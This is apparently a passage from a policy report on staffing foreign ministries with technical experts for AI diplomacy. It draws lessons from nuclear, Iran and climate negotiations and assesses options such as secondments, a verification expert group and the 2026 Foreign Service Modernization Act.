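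The next round of the dialogue was due in November. In a column for the Chinese magazine Caixin published on the 24th, Gilad Abiri (2026) argued that the dialogue should next cover what developers must do before they release a system. By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the round had taken place or named the people it would send. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

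## What kept experts and gave them influence, and what follows for AI

The last column of the table gives the highest level of evidence that each case reaches. Level 1 is evidence that an expert was present, level 2 that a text changed, level 3 that a government's position changed, and level 4 that the outcome changed.

| Case | Route of recruitment | Employer | Typical stay | Access to decision-makers | Highest level |
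|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test ban | Governments appointed physicists and seismologists | Universities, weapons laboratories, seismic institutes | Seven weeks in 1958; up to 20 years in the standing expert group | Through national delegations | 3 for the new data of 1959; 2 for the standing group |
| Iran nuclear talks, 2013–2015 | State Department borrowed laboratory staff | Energy Department laboratories | Often a whole career at the laboratory | Through the energy secretary, who joined the talks in 2015 | 2, possibly 4 |
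| Scientists in the State Department | Temporary appointments, fellowships, civil service jobs | Mostly the State Department; the arms control agency ACDA until 1999 | 15 months for the first attachés, one or two years for fellows, often ten or more for civil servants | Weak, except that ACDA's director could go to the president | 1; close to 3 for ACDA |
| Britain's scientific adviser and Denmark's technology ambassador | Seconded professors in Britain; a career diplomat, then an outsider, in Denmark | Universities; Danish foreign ministry | About two and a half to four and a half years | Good with ministers in Britain; poor with company leaders for Denmark | 1 |
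| Climate talks | Authors for the UN climate panel; advisers on loan to island states | Universities and research institutes | Several years, or decades for a few delegates | Direct in small island states | 3 for the islands' 1.5 °C position |
| State Department cyber and AI staff | Civil service jobs and diplomatic postings | State Department | Ten years or more for some, until the 2025 layoffs | Secretary's office at first, lower later | 1 |
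| AI institutes | Direct hiring, often from companies | Science and commerce departments | Under three years for Britain's first leaders | Direct to Britain's prime minister and technology ministers | 1, possibly 2 |
| US–China talks on AI | Not public | Not public | Not public | Through cabinet officials since 2026 | None established |

The ratings are judgements, and secrecy probably lowers some of them, because a government that follows an expert's advice rarely publishes the resulting instructions. Five of the eight cases are wholly or largely American, so their lessons may apply less to small ministries.

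### Who stayed and who had influence

Experts stayed longest when their employer needed their skills for its own work, whether or not diplomats were asking for help. The seismologists' institutes studied earthquakes and explosions between sessions in Geneva, and the US laboratories kept their centrifuge specialists through years when nobody was talking to Iran. The British AI institute also needs its experts for its own research, but its first leaders left their posts within three years. Companies compete hard for people who understand frontier AI, probably harder than they ever did for specialists in detecting nuclear tests.

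Some specialists also stayed for a long time inside foreign ministries. Canada's trade experts arrived together and had an obvious use. Many of the State Department's arms control specialists had civil service jobs that did not require them to rotate between postings, but those jobs gave them little protection from the layoffs of July 2025.

In these cases, the best evidence that experts changed a government's position comes from those who were involved only briefly or from outside, rather than from those who served longest. British scientists assessed the danger to Tokyo within days in 2011, and a German institute's study helped the island states settle on 1.5 °C. Both answered questions that governments had asked and not yet decided. The standing group of seismologists worked for 20 years and mostly changed texts, but its work meant that a design was ready when governments finally wanted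 a treaty.

A ministry therefore needs to keep some experts for a long time, so that it has an answer ready, and to let them speak before it settles its position. Neither guarantees good advice. Romney's estimate of how many Soviet earthquakes would look like explosions, made after the experts had agreed on a system, was wrong by a factor of hundreds but still helped to narrow the American position.

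Formal rank helped experts less than one might expect. The cyber unit kept working on UN norms despite its demotion, and a seat on the British ministry's management board did not protect the scientific adviser's research budget. Rank helped more when the expert could also make decisions, as the American energy secretary could in the Iran talks.

### Turnover and the length of negotiations

If a foreign ministry hires six AI experts and a quarter of them leave each year, about 2.5 (6 × 0.75³) remain after three years. If half leave each year, 0.75 (6 × 0.5³) remain. The ministry can fill the empty posts, but the new people will not have heard what the other side in a negotiation said about a clause two years earlier.

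The next table applies the same calculation to the length of real negotiations. It adds a rate of 8 per cent, roughly the share of permanent civil servants who left the State Department in fiscal year 2006.

| Period | 8 per cent leave each year | 25 per cent | 50 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months (Iran, interim deal to final agreement) | 5.2 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 3 years | 4.7 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 7 years (the island states' campaign, 2008–2015) | 3.3 | 0.8 | under 0.1 |
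| 20 years (the seismologists' group) | 1.1 | under 0.1 | practically none |

A team that loses half its members each year can barely staff a short negotiation from start to finish. At that rate, a team of six would have kept about one of its original members over the 28 months between the first US–China meeting on AI, in Geneva, and the next, in New York.

Of the 32 people named in the 1978 photograph of the seismologists' group, at least eight were also in the one taken 18 years later, a loss of about 7 per cent a year. This is a rough figure, because a photograph shows only who attended that session, but it suggests that ordinary civil service turnover is low enough for a group to last through a very long negotiation without unusual loyalty.

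Fixed terms cause greater losses than the percentages suggest. If all six experts are fellows on two-year terms, none is left after three years. Losses can also exceed the average by chance. If half the experts leave each year and each decides independently, there is a 45 per cent chance that none of the original six remains after three years. Departures are often not independent, though, as when the State Department dismissed all five civil servants in its technology envoy's office.

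### What is different about frontier AI

Governments own the laboratories that hold most nuclear expertise, but private companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI. The US Energy Department's laboratories could supply experts for the Iran talks, whereas the US government consulted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI before its talks with China on AI. An independent academic can often check a claim about centrifuges or sea level, but may have no way to check what an unreleased model can do.

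Technical knowledge of AI also goes out of date quickly. The physics behind a 2015 limit on centrifuges was decades old, but by one estimate Chinese models closed most of their gap with American ones during 2026. An engineer who joined a ministry two years ago may never have worked with the kind of model now under discussion. Knowledge of a negotiation's history stays useful much longer. The ministry therefore has to retain the people who remember the talks while regularly replacing or retraining the people who know the models, and a single career path will not do both well.

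Recruitment is harder because leading AI companies can pay far more than the $191,900 at the top of the State Department's mid-career scheme or the £145,000 at Britain's AI institute. Slow hiring then drives away some of the people who would accept the government's pay. *Building on a Bedrock of Innovation at State* (Burke, 2025) cites a 2022 GAO report which found that hiring for the department's information technology jobs could take up to two years, and that qualified candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. By comparison, the British institute tested over 30 advanced models in not much more than two years.

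GAO's two-year figure covers the whole hiring process, including the security clearance, for people who run computer systems. A small AI team with a minister's support might hire faster, but clearance would remain an obstacle, partly because the United States rarely clears foreign citizens and many AI researchers there are foreign.

Conflicts of interest are hard to avoid because there are so few leading companies. An expert may have worked for one, own shares in one or hope to join one. Denmark's first technology ambassador left for Microsoft, and the first director of the US institute and the organiser of Britain's Bletchley summit both joined Anthropic. A ministry could require experts to sell their shares and wait a year before joining a company they had dealt with. Such rules would deter some good candidates, and the ministry would have to decide how many it could do without.

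### The case for generalists

Many officials think a foreign ministry does not need its own AI experts, and the cases give them a fair amount of support. The most successful use of technical advice in the Iran talks drew on another department's laboratories. Britain's technology ministers and the prime minister's staff have done much of its frontier AI diplomacy. China also relies on another department. The Tony Blair Institute's *A Leaders' Guide to Building a Tech-Forward Foreign Policy* (2022) reported that China's technology ministry had about 140 specialised diplomats in embassies in more than 50 countries, who had identified 642 opportunities for Chinese organisations between 2015 and 2020. Finding investments is different from negotiating limits, but the foreign ministry did not need to employ the specialists for this scheme.

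Diplomats also know things that engineers do not. Joe Devanny, a guest contributor to RUSI, pointed out that foreign ministries can explain how other governments think about a technology, report on research abroad, and prevent contradictions between the many departments that now deal directly with foreign governments. Some disputes, such as the one over American chip exports to China, are not mainly technical.

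Specialists can also narrow a policy. People who build tests for a living may assume that better testing will solve a problem that is really about trust or money. In 1958 physicists strayed into deciding how much risk was acceptable, and in the 1990s an American expert presented the option closest to his government's position as the cheapest. The risk is greater in AI because a few experts sit on several of the bodies that advise governments, and many have ties to the companies that a treaty would restrict. If a ministry hired six people from the same background, they could all give it the same advice.

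The weak point in this argument is that support from other departments works only when somebody asks for it. The US laboratories still had their nuclear experts in February 2026, but according to a former official, the envoys took none to Geneva. Antony Blinken said as US secretary of state, in a remark quoted by the Tony Blair Institute, that he had to have experts present even to find out whether a question called for them. A systems engineer who had worked in the office of the State Department's science adviser wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2025) that expertise usually exists somewhere in the department, but is uncoordinated or underused, or "arrives too late to shape the conversation".

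Staff losses at the ministry are only part of this problem. In 2026 The Foreign Service Journal reported on an event where speakers said the 2025 layoffs had weakened the American response to crises, including in the Iran negotiations. But those speakers were defending dismissed colleagues, and most of the government's nuclear scientists had never worked for the State Department.

The generalists are probably right that diplomats should lead the talks and that most technical work should happen elsewhere. But the ministry still needs a few people who can recognise a technical question, know whom to call and see the draft in time.

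### A small team with a right to comment

The simplest way to meet that need is for a team of perhaps six people to see every negotiating instruction on AI before a minister approves it. The State Department, for example, could require a technical memorandum alongside the legal one. In 2015, the National Research Council wanted the department's science adviser to have a similar right to comment.

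Six salaries at the pay the State Department offers mid-career entrants would total about $0.6 million to $1.2 million a year, compared with the cyber bureau's annual budget of $24 million before its break-up. Delay is a bigger drawback than the expense, because every extra office that has to clear a paper slows it down. A short deadline, after which the paper moves on without the team's comments, would limit the delay.

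If the team fails, the reason will probably be political. A new minister can close it or stop reading its comments. In the US nuclear deal with India, the department's leaders went ahead over the objections of their own specialists. Writing the team into law would help a little, although the law on the cyber bureau did more to preserve its name than its staff. The team's right to comment should also be limited to facts and feasibility. In the test-ban talks, Peter Marshall gave delegations six possible networks with their costs and let them choose. The team could do the same with, for example, several thresholds for reporting an AI incident.

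### Staggered secondments from an AI institute

The ministry could fill most of those posts with secondees from an AI institute. This would extend existing practice more than it would follow a published plan. Britain has long borrowed professors as scientific advisers, and Norway's foreign ministry paid a seismic institute for its experts' work in Geneva.

Staggering arrivals helps keep experience in the ministry. If six people serve two years each and one arrives every four months, the ministry always has someone with at least 20 months' experience and never loses more than one person at a time. If all six arrive together, it loses all their experience at once every two years. Secondees also return to the institute, where the ministry can still reach them and they encounter new models again before their knowledge is too old.

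Even with staggered terms, the ministry would need one or two permanent people who remember the earlier rounds of a long negotiation. A diplomat who has chosen to stay on the subject could fill this role as well as an engineer could.

Sending six people would take about a twentieth of the British institute's technical staff, a real sacrifice for a body already short of time. The US centre has $10 million a year and has lost a run of directors, so it could hardly spare them. Institutes would probably send the people they needed least unless a posting helped a researcher's career, so their leaders would have to promise that it would. The plan also depends on the British institute staying well informed, and in September 2026 it briefly lost early access to some American models.

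### Technical careers and mid-career hiring

A permanent career track may not be enough to keep technical diplomats. Lexow proposed one for scientists in 1966, and the State Department later ran a small science track, but its members won few promotions before the department abolished it.

The American promotion system would make the same failure likely today. Under its "up-or-out" rule, diplomats must leave if they spend too many years at one rank. A small group of AI specialists with few senior posts open to them would lose members this way even if everyone wanted to stay. The main burden of a track is therefore the senior jobs that the ministry would have to reserve for it, as Canada did when it created a senior grade for specialists. Members of an AI track would also be years away from research by the time they reached those jobs, so the track would suit people who specialise in verification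 and the history of the talks better than people hired for what they know about current models.

The State Department's lateral entry pilot, which Congress ordered, brings in people with recent experience but requires only one assignment in their field. The department could fix this cheaply by letting AI entrants stay on the subject and compete with each other for promotion. The experience requirement would still exclude many candidates, and it fits badly with the US government personnel office's aim for at least 33 per cent of outside hires to be early in their careers (Newhouse 2026, *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*).

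Burke proposed recruiting younger people through an existing scheme, the Foreign Affairs Information Technology Fellowship. It takes up to 15 people a year, pays up to $43,500 annually towards two years of study, and requires five years of service in return. He wanted it to take at least 100 a year. Each intake of 100 would cost up to $8.7 million in academic funding, before salaries and internships. The service requirement would help retention, since fellows who stay for five years would outlast many negotiations.

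But Burke's fellows would mostly run and buy computer systems, because he was concerned about the department's record of failed technology projects. A similar scheme for AI policy would produce junior staff who had never worked at a leading AI company. They could become good at asking questions, and after five years some would know the talks better than anyone else in the ministry, but they could not replace the institute's researchers.

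### A standing expert group on AI verification

Before anyone negotiates a treaty, a group of government-appointed experts could work out how one country might check another's promises about frontier AI. VERTIC has proposed such a group for nuclear disarmament, modelled on the test-ban seismologists. The published ideas for AI are narrower. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has suggested technical exchanges between the United States and China, and the Chinese account Yuyuan Tantian has called for a common scale of risk.

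The closest existing body, the network of AI institutes, does not include China, the member that would matter most. A new group could begin by discussing which incidents the US and China should report to each other, a question their alert channel has left open. It could practise on openly available models, as American, British and Singaporean testers did with Llama 3.1. Members could study these models without revealing secrets, just as seismologists could study earthquakes.

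Each government would have to provide only a few researchers' time and some travel, but for years and with no certainty that a treaty would follow. The group could fail because companies will not share what it needs, or because one side tells its experts to gather information without sharing any. It could also be too slow. The seismologists took about 20 months to produce their first full report, and an AI group working at that speed would have to avoid tying its conclusions to particular models. It could propose a procedure for reporting incidents, which might last, rather than a list of dangerous test scores, which would soon be useless.

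### A reserve of cleared outsiders

A ministry could also keep a list of scientists from universities, institutes and companies who already have security clearance and have agreed to help when called. The State Department piloted something similar called "Ask-a-Scientist", which matched embassy staff with vetted experts who could answer within days. The questions covered subjects such as semiconductors, green hydrogen and sustainable fishing. The engineer who wrote in The Foreign Service Journal reported strong demand, but she had helped to build and run the tool and gave no figures.

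A reserve would be cheap, since the ministry would pay mainly for clearances and the days people worked. It would also avoid the pay problem, because members would keep their other jobs. Its worst weakness is that those jobs would create conflicts of interest, since an employee of an AI company could not properly advise on a clause that restricted the company. The ministry would have to limit what company staff saw, or use mainly academics and former employees who had sold their shares.

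The more common danger is that nobody calls on the experts in a reserve, as many former Jefferson fellows have found. Someone on the in-house team would probably need to have using the reserve as part of their job.

### The Foreign Service Modernization Act

Congress is considering a different kind of reserve in the *Foreign Service Modernization Act* (2026), which two U.S. House Republicans, Mike Lawler and Brian Mast, introduced on 2 June 2026. Its sponsors described it as the first comprehensive review of the 1980 law on the diplomatic service, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Foreign Service Modernization Act* (2026).

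The bill would create a Diplomatic Reserve Corps as a pilot, with at least 250 members in the first year and up to 250 more in each of the following three. Only retired members of the Foreign Service could join. The department would call them up mainly for wars, evacuations, disasters and similar emergencies, so the corps would add experienced generalists and few, if any, AI experts. The department's final report to Congress would have to consider admitting people with technical and other specialist skills, so outsiders might be able to join later.

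The pilot could end before Congress receives that report on whether to continue it. The pilot would have to start within nine months of the law's enactment, and the report would be due up to three years after the start. But the pilot seems to end three years after enactment (the word "years" is missing from the text). A separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Diplomatic Reserve Corps Act of 2026* (2026), had proposed a reserve corps in March.

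The bill's AI training would reach far more people. Every member of the service, including ambassadors, would have to take yearly training in cyber security, the use of technology and "artificial intelligence governance". Most of the required subjects are about working safely, such as recognising phishing emails, protecting devices and using AI tools responsibly. One subject, the security of semiconductor supply chains, bears on foreign policy, but none covers how to test a frontier model or verify a limit on one. The training would make the department harder to hack and might help diplomats notice a technical question, but it would not prepare them to negotiate on it.

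Other parts of the bill could help more, depending on how the department used them:

- Officers would have to complete set training before promotion above a middle rank, FS-03. The department could include AI and emerging technologies in it.
- Diplomats would need experience at another agency before rising past a certain rank. Some could spend that time at the government's AI testing centre, which would be a secondment in the opposite direction.
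- An independent commission would review the service's career tracks and could recommend adding one for technology.
- Officers who took outside training or postings would have some protection against harm to their careers.

The diplomats' union, AFSA, welcomed the protection for outside training but thought some other provisions impractical. It warned that some officers would reach the limit on years in their rank before they could finish the training, and that there are few postings at other agencies (AFSA 2026). It suggested applying the training rule only to new recruits. The union is partly protecting its current members, but the training rule does conflict with the limit on years in rank, which would be awkward for anyone who had spent two years learning a technical subject.

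The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 9 June by 38 votes to 2. Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who voted for it, said the department needed more expertise and funding after the 2025 cuts (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Rep. Sara Jacobs Pushes to Strengthen Capacity and Effectiveness at State Department*, 2026). In July the committee attached changes to a companion bill. The changes gave the department five years to introduce the rule on serving at other agencies and added a simulation exercise to the training requirement.

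Lawler had also offered the whole text as an addition to the annual defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). In August AFSA expected parts of it to reach the final defence bill, along with a Senate plan to keep 8 to 10 per cent of the department's staff in long-term training at any time. That would be a large change, since the department has lately sent 12 to 15 diplomats a year to universities. AFSA did not expect a final vote until after the November elections and thought the package might still collapse. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December. Even if the provisions pass, they include no funding, and AFSA told its members to expect delays until Congress provides it.
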